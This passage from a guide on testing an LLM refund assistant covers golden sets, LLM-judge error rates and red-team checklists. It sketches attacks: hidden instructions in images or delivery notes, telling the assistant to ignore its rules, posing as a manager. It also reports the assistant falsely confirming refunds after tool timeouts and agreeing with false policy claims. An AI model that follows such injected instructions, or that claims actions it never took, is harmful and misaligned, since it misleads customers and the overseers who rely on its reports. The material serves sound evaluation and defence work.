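The assistant passed comfortably overall, but when the tool timed out, it told six of twenty customers that their money was on its way. Adding more easy policy questions would raise the overall score without fixing this problem.

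Real results can be just as uneven. In tests by Li and colleagues, the older model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks and 8% on car insurance tasks. Its average over all five business areas was 32%, which would have led a retailer to underestimate how well the model did on its tasks and an insurer to overestimate it.

The score for a single case can hide a severe error in the same way. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That is sensible when engineers are comparing versions, but for a release decision, Li and colleagues' stricter rule seems safer because it passes a task only if every check passes. With partial credit, an assistant could get three-quarters of the marks for a polite, well-explained conversation that ends in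 a false refund confirmation.

GitHub used a separate threshold for recall, the share of real credentials that its system still reported after filtering. Hiding a real leaked password was worse than showing a developer one more false alarm, so the company tried to reduce false alarms as far as possible without letting recall fall by more than a set amount. A version that broke this limit could not advance, however many false alarms it removed.

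On the offline dataset, the chosen version removed 95% of the false alarms and kept recall within the limit. GitHub doesn't disclose the limit or the size of the dataset, so outsiders can't judge how many real credentials the filter might miss. The company treated the result as grounds for a controlled online experiment, not as proof that the feature would work everywhere.

The shop had already set a threshold of 98% for the refund assistant in cases where customers misstate the policy. Scoring 98% on a small set doesn't show that the assistant meets it. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, the shop would need to test 149 of these cases with no failures, or 236 with one. The shop also requires every refund the assistant announces to appear in the payment records. No test can prove a rate of 100%, so this requirement can only work as a rule that one false confirmation stops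 the release until somebody has found the cause.

### How a golden set goes wrong

Cases with one checkable answer are the easiest to write and grade, so a set tends to fill up with them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily. Dropping every case that the labellers disputed also skews the set towards easy cases, since the disputed ones are often difficult. GitHub found that its model could assess the wrong string when a more suspicious-looking one appeared nearby, a mistake that tidy examples with only one candidate string would never have exposed. Rudd and colleagues point out that the usual sign of a set that is too easy is a high score alongside unhappy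 users. At the shop, complaints would keep arriving about types of conversation with few or no test cases.

When test cases have leaked into the prompt, the assistant does much better on those cases than on new ones. It might pass 99% of the engineers' collection but 91% of the cases held back. Rewording the engineers' cases can also reveal a leak, because an assistant that has only been given the answers may fail when the question changes slightly. Searching the prompt for phrases from the test set takes a few seconds and will find any direct copying.

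Single questions are easier to write than conversations, but they leave out much of what happens in a chat. A customer may give her order number in the first message, ask about a different item in the third, and mention a sixty-day policy in the fifth. A neutral question about the time limit also can't test for sycophancy, because it gives the assistant no false claim to agree with. If the set contains too few conversations, live failures will tend to come late in the chat, after a first answer that looks fine. Scripting a conversation in advance is awkward, because the customer's third message may make no sense if the assistant's second reply is unexpected. Li and colleagues used a language model to play the customer, and it gave some relevant facts only when the agent asked for them.

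Reference answers go out of date when the business changes. Suppose the shop extends its limit from thirty days to forty-five. If the assistant reads the new policy page, it will give correct answers and fail the old test cases, and so many sudden failures are easy to notice. If the search step still fetches the old page, the assistant will tell customers thirty days, which matches the old reference answers, so every case will pass. To prevent this, the shop can record which paragraph of the policy each case depends on and make one person responsible for reviewing those cases whenever the paragraph changes.

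## Grading answers with a second model

The refund shop runs 300 cases eight times after every change, which produces 2,400 conversations to grade. Code can check the payment records, but it can't easily determine whether a freely worded reply gets the returns policy right. An LLM judge can do this at least some of the time, and far faster than the shop's staff, but its mistakes affect the pass rate.

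### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic judge as a model that takes an answer and some supporting context and returns a verdict. For the coat that arrived forty-five days ago, the judge would receive the customer's messages, the assistant's reply and the grading criteria. It might return a sentence of reasoning followed by "fail".

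The verdict can be pass or fail, or a mark on a scale. A ten-point scale records more detail, but somebody has to define what a seven means. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, preferred two levels or a handful, expecting judges to agree more closely with experts that way. The shop's release decision is yes or no anyway, so the shop loses little by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion, such as whether the reply gives the thirty-day limit. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. Staff should grade the replies marked "Unknown" themselves, because leaving them out would probably remove the hardest cases.

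A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This helps an engineer choose between two prompts, but an acceptance test has to grade each answer on its own. If both answers wrongly promise a refund on the coat, the judge would still pick one of them.

The judge does better when it has a source to check the answer against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges, whose F1 scores rose from about 0.2 without the source text to between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. At the shop, a judge without the policy page could not check whether the limit was thirty days or sixty.

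Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models regraded 92 health answers that another judge had got wrong. They repeated its error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. The median of the three did not beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found a small gain from combining six judges, which together scored about 0.85 at telling safe from unsafe actions, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone.

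Some judges can use tools. You et al. point out that a judge limited to text can't access database records or files, so it can't confirm what an agent did, but tools have brought uneven gains in the tests they compare. A judge with access to the shop's payment records could look up a promised refund, though plain code could do this more reliably. DeShong et al. leave checks against known facts to code and give the judge only what a written rubric can define.

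A judge model's findings help only if the release check uses them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chat agent, similar to the refund assistant, that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations, the automated release check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Over 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about mishandled order confirmations or wrong basket contents. Its form had boxes only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of these notes under brand voice. The release check did not use the judge's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the software hung or broke a fixed rule.

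### Position, length and family

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of this, GPT-5.4 was eight points off, and the small Qwen 3 8B was nineteen points off. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more than twelve points off even though its verdicts barely changed between runs, so rerunning a judge will not expose this bias. Testers can detect it by swapping the order of the answers, or avoid it by grading each answer separately.

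Studies disagree on how much an answer's length affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two in any of the 21 judges. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges of answers about images and text, found them more easily swayed by length than by position. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, whereas *MM-JudgeBias* compared an answer with a wordier version of itself. The shop could run a test like the one in *MM-JudgeBias* in an afternoon by padding twenty replies and checking whether any verdicts change.

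Researchers also worry that judges favour their own model family. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models mark their own and one another's explanations of merchant risk out of ten, then compared each model's mark for its own work with the average from the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked itself 0.77 points above that average and Grok 4 marked itself 0.71 above, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet marked themselves about 0.3 below. Hiding the models' names reduced these gaps by about a quarter. A judge that is strict with every model also gets a negative figure on this measure, and the two models with negative figures were the closest to human experts. In the clinical study, an apparent preference for the judge's own family disappeared once the researchers allowed for the type of fault.

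Using a judge from a different model maker is an easy precaution, but it won't guarantee fair marks. General leniency may matter more to the shop. The judges in the merchant-risk study gave marks 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment-industry experts did.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

A judge can fail a good answer or pass a bad one, and a single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. *Sensitivity*, written q₁, is the share of good answers that the judge passes. *Specificity*, written q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails.

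Let θ be the assistant's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that a careful person would mark as good. The judge passes a fraction q₁ of those. Bad answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge passes a fraction 1 − q₀ of them by mistake. The expected pass rate p is the sum of the two groups:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), so

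θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, which means the judge must pass good answers more often than bad ones.

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the judge will mark 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 93.9%, of answers correct. If accuracy falls to 80%, the judge will mark 91.8% correct, and an assistant that got everything wrong would still score 75%. At 50,000 conversations a month, the fall from 90% to 80% means 5,000 more customers get a bad answer, but the score on the shop's dashboard drops by only about two points.

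When accuracy changes, the judge's average score changes by only q₀ + q₁ − 1 times as much, which is 0.21 times here. Even a flawless assistant would score 96% on average, so it would usually miss a threshold of 98%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and adjusts the threshold to match. For this judge, a threshold of 98% true accuracy becomes a score of 95.6%, less than two points above the average score of an assistant that is right only 90% of the time.

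Low specificity also weakens a test result with no failures. With a perfect grader, the shop could rule out a failure rate above about 1% after 300 passes out of 300. If the grader flags only a quarter of bad answers, the shop can rule out only rates above about 4%, or 2,000 conversations a month.

The correction removes the bias on average, but it magnifies uncertainty. Suppose the shop grades n answers with the judge and measures the judge's error rates on m₁ good and m₀ bad answers that staff have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

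[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 1,000 judged answers, 100 labelled answers of each kind and a corrected estimate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 points. Lee and colleagues' adjusted interval for small samples runs from roughly 73% to 100%, so the shop could not tell whether its assistant was almost always right or wrong about a quarter of the time.

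Judging more answers would hardly narrow the margin, which would be about ±17 points even with an unlimited number. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set, and most of it from the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. If the judge's true sensitivity were 0.94 instead of 0.96, the same pass rate of 93.9% would imply an accuracy of over 99%.

The shop might do better to skip the judge. If staff labelled 200 randomly chosen answers, they could estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about four points. If only one answer in ten is bad, they would have to read about 1,000 to find 100 naturally occurring bad ones, and those 1,000 labels would be enough to estimate accuracy to within two points without a judge.

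Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats using the same labels for direct grading. The judge must be more accurate as the assistant improves. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and judged answers are unlimited, their condition requires both rates to be at least about 93% when the assistant's true accuracy is 90%, and about 98% when its accuracy is 98%. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons.

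### The agreeableness-bias study

The figures of 0.96 and 0.25 come from *Beyond Consensus* by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). They asked 14 language models to write feedback that would help high-school students fix mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs, written for 69 assignments. The same models then judged all the feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the proposed fix and the test results, and had to analyse the mistakes before giving its verdict.

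Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on the five sets added for this study. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across these models. Most judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid comments (sensitivity) but less than 25% of the invalid ones (specificity). Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but also the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

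The judges usually overestimated quality, though the largest single error was an underestimate. Experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Nearly a tenth of all verdicts were missing or unusable, often because the judge had not reproduced the comment or line number in the required format.

Jain and colleagues first combined the judges' verdicts by majority vote. The majority vote's largest error across the six labelled models was 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 after they repaired many of the missing verdicts. They then tried a *minority veto*, which marks a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto's largest error was 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it.

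The veto was much better at estimating the share of valid comments than at finding the invalid ones. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimate was nearly right because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments, which roughly offset the invalid ones it passed. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

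The third method was a regression. Jain and colleagues wrote the pass-rate equation above for every pair of feedback writer and judge, then used the 196 observed pass rates to estimate 42 unknowns: 14 accuracies, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities. Without human labels, the regression did badly, with errors of up to 15.8 points, because good feedback and lenient judges both produce high pass rates. With human labels for one writer, it did as well as the best vote. With labels for five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points across six such predictions. This isn't strictly comparable with the veto's 2.8 points, which was the veto's worst result.

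The regression suits an organisation that compares many models and already has full sets of human labels for several of them. The shop has one assistant, so the simpler correction fits it better. Both methods assume that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the answers. The study covers only one task, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Specificity in 2026

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models each judge the other seven's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, without seeing the answer key. On questions that included images, GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and 40.2% of wrong ones, for a specificity of about 60%. That is far above 25%, but the tasks differ too much to credit the whole gain to better models.

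On the text-only questions, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and answering model would have saved any human labels compared with direct grading. On the questions with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right nearly as often. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct grading.

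Some judge models are strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a judge model the official answers to legal questions and compared its verdicts with human ones. Based on the published counts, the model accepted 85% of the answers that humans marked correct (its sensitivity) and rejected about 97% of those they marked incorrect (its specificity). Most of its mistakes were rejections of correct answers that gave little detail.

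The table shows how each judge would score the shop's assistant if its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, assuming the judge's error rates were the same on refund conversations.

| Judge and task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported at 90% | Reported at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, student feedback (Jain and colleagues) | 96% | 25% | 93.9% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student feedback (Jain and colleagues) | 83.8% | 53.5% | 80.1% | 76.3% |
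| GPT-5.5, questions with images (Choi and colleagues) | 84.4% | 59.8% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Judge with official answers, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 85% | 97% | 76.8% | 68.6% |

When the assistant is right 90% of the time, the legal judge's raw score is the furthest from the truth. Yet this judge is the most useful of the four, because its score falls by more than eight points when the assistant's accuracy falls by ten. Its errors are mostly in one direction, and the correction removes them easily. A team that chose the judge with the most plausible pass rate would have picked the first one.

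Many, but not all, of the other judges tested in 2026 were lenient. The three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked four models to spot human rights violations. Three missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and ChatGPT did the opposite.

### Judges that agree with people

A poor LLM judge can still agree with human graders at a high rate, most easily when bad answers are rare. Defenders of LLM judges reply that human graders make mistakes too, and that a good judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Early work by Zheng, cited by DeShong and colleagues, gives this some support. In that work, strong judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time.

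If 950 of the assistant's next 1,000 answers are good and 50 are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with staff 95% of the time. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 agrees about 92% of the time. It fails about 50 answers, which is the right number, so its reported pass rate is correct. But 38 of the answers it fails are good, and it catches only 12 or 13 of the bad ones. Its Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is about 0.2.

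Better judges also give mostly false warnings when faults are rare enough. In the clinical study, if one action in 100 were unsafe, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real fault, compared with 63% if five in 100 were unsafe.

Norman and colleagues found a gap between agreement and kappa in all 21 of their judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably explain part of this gap, because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people rated equal and the kappa apparently includes them. With no ties and an even split between the two answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.7. The warning about raw agreement still applies, but 0.48 may make these judges look worse than they are.

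Human disagreement complicates the comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three datasets of ratings by several people, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. Researchers usually measure how well a judge agrees with the median human rating, then compare that with how well individual people agree with one another. This favours the judge because a median is steadier than one person's rating.

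He and colleagues corrected for this by leaving out one person at a time and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For code readability, the model Mistral Large scored 0.28 and agreement between individual people was 0.23, so the model appeared to beat them, but a left-out person scored 0.40. Overall, the best judge from each original study fell below this fairer human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. Two systems that combine several judging agents reached the human level on readability but mostly fell short elsewhere.

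Model judges seemed to outperform people on the items that people disputed most. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. He et al. then replaced the judge with a human rater and used only the other raters' disagreements to select the disputed summaries. That rater led the baseline by a similar margin. Choosing items because certain people disagreed on them makes those people look unreliable, so anyone outside the group looks better by comparison.

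The argument from human agreement is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least for subjective qualities such as clarity or tone. Whether a reply states the thirty-day limit is more objective, and two members of staff should rarely disagree about it once the policy is clear. The shop can trust a judge more on this than on whether a reply "sounds sympathetic", provided the shop measures how many bad answers the judge catches.

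### Calibrating a judge

*Calibrating* a judge means measuring its error rates against human labels. Those labels have to come from the shop's own conversations, because a judge's ranking on other data is a poor guide. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. Comparing judges with one another can't replace human labels because, as DeShong and colleagues warn, judges can share a bias and agree on the wrong answer.

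As with the golden set, two staff members should label each answer separately, and neither should see the judge's verdict first. The engineers can use some of these answers to improve the judge's instructions, but they should measure sensitivity and specificity on the rest, just as they hold back cases when tuning the assistant. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt may not make the judge more accurate. In *UDHRBench*, the examples mainly made judges stricter or more lenient, which raises one error rate while lowering the other.

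The best mix of good and bad answers to label depends on what the judge is for. If the shop only wants an overall pass rate, most of the labelled answers should be good ones, because sensitivity causes most of the uncertainty. By a formula that Choi and colleagues give, the best split of 200 labels in the earlier example is about 160 good and 40 bad, which narrows the margin from ±18 points to ±16. If the shop wants the judge to stop bad answers, it needs to label more bad ones, because with only 40, an estimated specificity of 25% would have a margin of about ±13 points.

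Bad answers are scarce once the assistant works well. Staff can collect them from earlier, worse versions of the assistant or write deliberately wrong replies. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, though.

The mix of faults among bad answers matters as much as the number of bad answers. Suppose the judge fails 90% of rude replies but only 10% of replies that misstate the policy. A labelled set with equal numbers of each would give a specificity of 50%. If nine in ten of the assistant's real mistakes are about policy, the specificity in use is 18%, and the correction will be badly off. Lee and colleagues show that their method still works when the share of bad answers changes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same in the labelled set as in use. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as long and short replies.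 The shop could do this for each type of fault, though it should expect the judge to be unable to detect some types. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges reading agents' logs could barely tell false reports of success from true ones.

Correcting scores with too few labels can also make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rank six models and compared the result with people's preferences. The raw scores gave exactly the right order in 86% of trials, but after a correction based on a tenth of the labelled data, the scores did so in only 46%. When they set aside 40% of the data for calibration, the correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. The shop should report the corrected score with its interval, and if the interval is too wide to support a decision, staff will have to grade more answers themselves.

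If a release check passes everything, no correction will work, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, which makes the denominator in the correction formula zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering agent, whose check reported no failures.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for documenting a judge, including which model version the judge uses, whether its test set contained hard cases, and how its owners plan to maintain or retire it. The version is especially important for the shop, because a model maker can change or withdraw the judge's model just as it can the assistant's.

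If staff change the judge model or reword the grading prompt, they need to recalibrate, which they can do by running the new judge on answers they have already labelled. If the shop replaces the assistant's model, the new model may make different kinds of mistakes, so staff will need to label some of its answers. If the returns policy changes, some of the old labels will be wrong. The judge's error rates can also drift as customers ask new kinds of question, so staff should label a small random sample of recent answers every month or so. That sample has to include answers the judge passed, because staff who review only the failures will never see the bad answers it let through.

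## Red-team checklists and reliance on the model maker's safety tests

A golden set mostly contains questions that the shop expects. Red-teaming adds deliberate attempts to make the assistant misbehave, and many testers choose what to attempt from a published list of risks. The model maker has run safety tests too, so the deployer has to decide which risks it can leave to the maker.

### What the lists cover

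One widely used list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. The table lists its entries in rank order, with invented examples from the refund assistant.

| Entry | What it covers | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text, images or audio that make the model follow an outsider's instructions | A customer hides an instruction in a photo of a broken kettle |
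| Sensitive information disclosure | Output that reveals private or confidential data | The assistant gives one customer another's address |
| Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the job needs | The refund tool accepts amounts above $100 |
| Supply chain | Unsafe components from outside suppliers | The chat software contains a compromised library |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from | Somebody plants false examples in the training data |
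| Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up large computing bills | A script makes the assistant look up orders all night |
| Misinformation | False output that people or other software act on | The assistant invents a returns rule |
| Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text | The assistant reveals when staff may make exceptions |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index behind the document search | The search fetches a page meant only for staff |
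| Improper output handling | Software that trusts the model's output without checking it | The chat window runs code that appears in a reply |

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security software company, explains the ranking. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of it. The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Voters put prompt injection first, but a ranking based only on incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if people seldom reported these attacks.

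Misinformation, by contrast, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. Practitioners may therefore be underrating misinformation, the entry closest to all three of the refund assistant's faults.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. The refund assistant needs both lists because it can pay out money as well as answer questions.

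The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks. Several overlap with OWASP's, including privacy, information security and outside components. Others concern harmful content, such as help with weapons, violent or hateful material, sexual abuse imagery and large-scale disinformation. The profile also covers bias, intellectual property and environmental costs. The remaining two are *confabulation*, which is false content stated confidently, and "human-AI configuration", which includes people relying too much on a system.

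### From an entry to a test

The shop first has to decide which entries matter. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests listing the product's common uses, asking which risks apply to each, and focusing on those that could cause serious harm. Excessive agency clearly matters for an assistant that pays refunds. Supply-chain faults matter too, but testers may not find them by chatting with the assistant, so engineers need to check the software.

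Microsoft's red team found one such fault in a video-processing product, where an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the team's work, which had covered over 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024. They recommend starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. At the shop, a tester might restate "excessive agency" as "the assistant refunds an order that belongs to somebody else".

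Testers then write inputs meant to cause that harm. A customer might tell the assistant to ignore its rules, pose as a manager, or build up to a forbidden request over several messages. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts the instruction in something the assistant reads, such as a delivery note. The form of the input can matter as much as the wording. One model that Microsoft's team tested usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. Testers can also have a language model generate variations, and in some tools an attacking model reads each reply and adjusts its next attempt.

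Red-team attempts should go through the same interface, filters and tools that customers use, but with a copy of the payment system so that no real money moves. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends this combination of realism and isolation.

Each attempt needs repeating because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a single trial will usually miss it, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent tries has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. For ordinary questions the shop cares most about how often a single run succeeds, but for attacks it also needs to know whether any run fails.

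When grading, testers should check the payment records as well as the reply. IMDA's suggested measures include the share of acceptable replies, the share of refusals, and the number of messages before the first unsafe reply. As with the golden set, an assistant shouldn't be able to pass by refusing everyone.

After a repair, the shop should rerun the golden set along with the attacks. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. For example, if engineers tell the assistant not to rely on customers' claims about the policy, it may start contradicting customers who are right.

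The best fix is often outside the model. A system prompt can instruct the assistant not to refund more than $100, but a persistent customer may persuade it to do so anyway. If the refund tool itself rejects larger amounts, the customer can't get one by persuading the model. The OWASP document, as Invicti quotes it, advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit what a fooled model can do. Such limits work much better for actions than for statements. The tool can block a refund on the forty-five-day-old coat, but the customer has already read the promise, and Air Canada and Aesthetify both had to answer for what their chatbots told people.

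### Scans, internal sessions and outside testers

An automated scan is the cheapest way to make many attempts. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates variations of an attack, runs it over several messages and scores the replies. Large runs also help testers estimate how often an attack works. Changi Airport had its customer chatbot tested this way by the firm PRISM Eval, whose software tried to elicit six kinds of bad output, including hate, illegal activity and misinformation.

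Scans are good at finding many variations of known weaknesses, but are less likely to catch an error that only somebody who knows the returns policy would recognise. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that LLM judges could identify hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in specialist fields such as medicine.

A clean scan means these attacks failed against this version of the assistant. The attempts aren't a random sample of what attackers will try, so the shop can't use the result to calculate an upper limit on real attackers' success rate, as it could for ordinary failures with a representative golden set.

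Even with a random sample, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) includes a testing firm's claim that about 10,000 are enough, and IMDA repeats it. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only 63%.

An internal session uses people who know the business. Somebody from the returns desk will think of the customer who asks on day twenty-nine but can't post the lamp until day thirty-two. The main cost is staff time. If six people spend four hours on it and each has ten conversations an hour, the shop gets 240 conversations for 24 hours of work, and a 38% chance of seeing a fault that occurs at random in one conversation out of 500. A session that finds no faults is therefore weak evidence about rare ones. The testers may also share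 the assumptions that their colleagues who designed the feature made about how customers behave.

NIST considers the testers' backgrounds important to the quality of the results. It suggests using members of the public, specialists or a mixture, and notes that people and AI tools may each be better at finding certain kinds of harm.

Outside testers bring experience of attacking other products. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, ran a pilot in 2025 that matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. Many projects took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, but two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Computing costs do not appear to have been significant. The most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 projects, was finding or generating suitable test data.

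The results of outside tests depend on how much the testers can see. When Advai tested a scam-checking service, it refined its attacks using its knowledge of how the service passed work from one step to the next. In some other projects, confidentiality rules restricted testers' access to system prompts, data or even the product. A report of no problems is less reassuring if the testers saw only the chat window than if they could also read the logs.

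The pilot's organisers chose not to see the test results, so their report has no failure rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe individual cases and don't give failure rates either, so we can't tell from either account which approach finds the most faults for the money. It probably makes sense for the shop to run a scan first, save its staff's time for questions that need knowledge of the business, and bring in outsiders if the assistant becomes able to do more damage.

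*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed research and industry practice and concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The criticism applies most clearly when a company announces that it has red-teamed a product but doesn't disclose who tested it, what they tried, how long they spent and what access they had.

### Would the lists lead a tester to the three faults?

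All three of the refund assistant's faults are false statements, which the lists cover. OWASP has an entry for misinformation. NIST's definition of confabulation includes output that diverges from the material the model received, so it covers a reply that contradicts the shop's policy page. NIST also lists over-reliance, which makes such a reply harmful. IMDA's description of its first risk, hallucination and inaccuracy, mentions company policies.

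But to find a fault, a tester also needs to know what triggers it. Somebody testing for misinformation would probably ask a neutral question about the time limit, which can't expose sycophancy.

A tester looking for prompt injection might falsely claim that the refund limit is sixty days and get the assistant to promise a refund. If the refund tool enforced the actual thirty-day limit, the refund would not go through, and the tester might record the attack as a failure. But the assistant would still have promised a refund in writing, and an honest customer who misremembered the policy could get the same promise.

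The false refund confirmation results from a timeout in the refund tool, whatever the customer's wording. A tester checking for "excessive agency" would look for actions the assistant took without permission, but here it claimed an action it hadn't taken. To test for this, the tester has to force a timeout, as in the golden set. If the test version of the refund tool always works, a scan won't cause a timeout, however many messages it sends.

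Singapore AISI's guidance comes closest to this test. It mentions tools that become unavailable and agents that falsely claim to have taken an action, and it recommends measuring whether an agent's claims match what it did. A tester who followed that advice would have a good chance of finding the fault.

The mattress answer also counts as misinformation, but a tester using a checklist would find it only by going through the list again when the shop's product range changed.

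OWASP's list comes from computer security, so many of its entries concern attackers. Other red-teaming guidance takes more account of ordinary users. Microsoft's team tests as both. In one operation its testers posed as people in distress, and in another they asked an image generator for everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They made 50 images from each prompt and counted the men and women. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

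IMDA similarly includes harmless and confusing prompts in its definition of red-teaming. In late 2024 it ran an exercise with testers from nine Asian countries, who found that cultural bias was not uncommon in everyday use. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval attacked it, and Guardrails AI simulated a range of realistic users to look for invented answers, toxic content and needless refusals.

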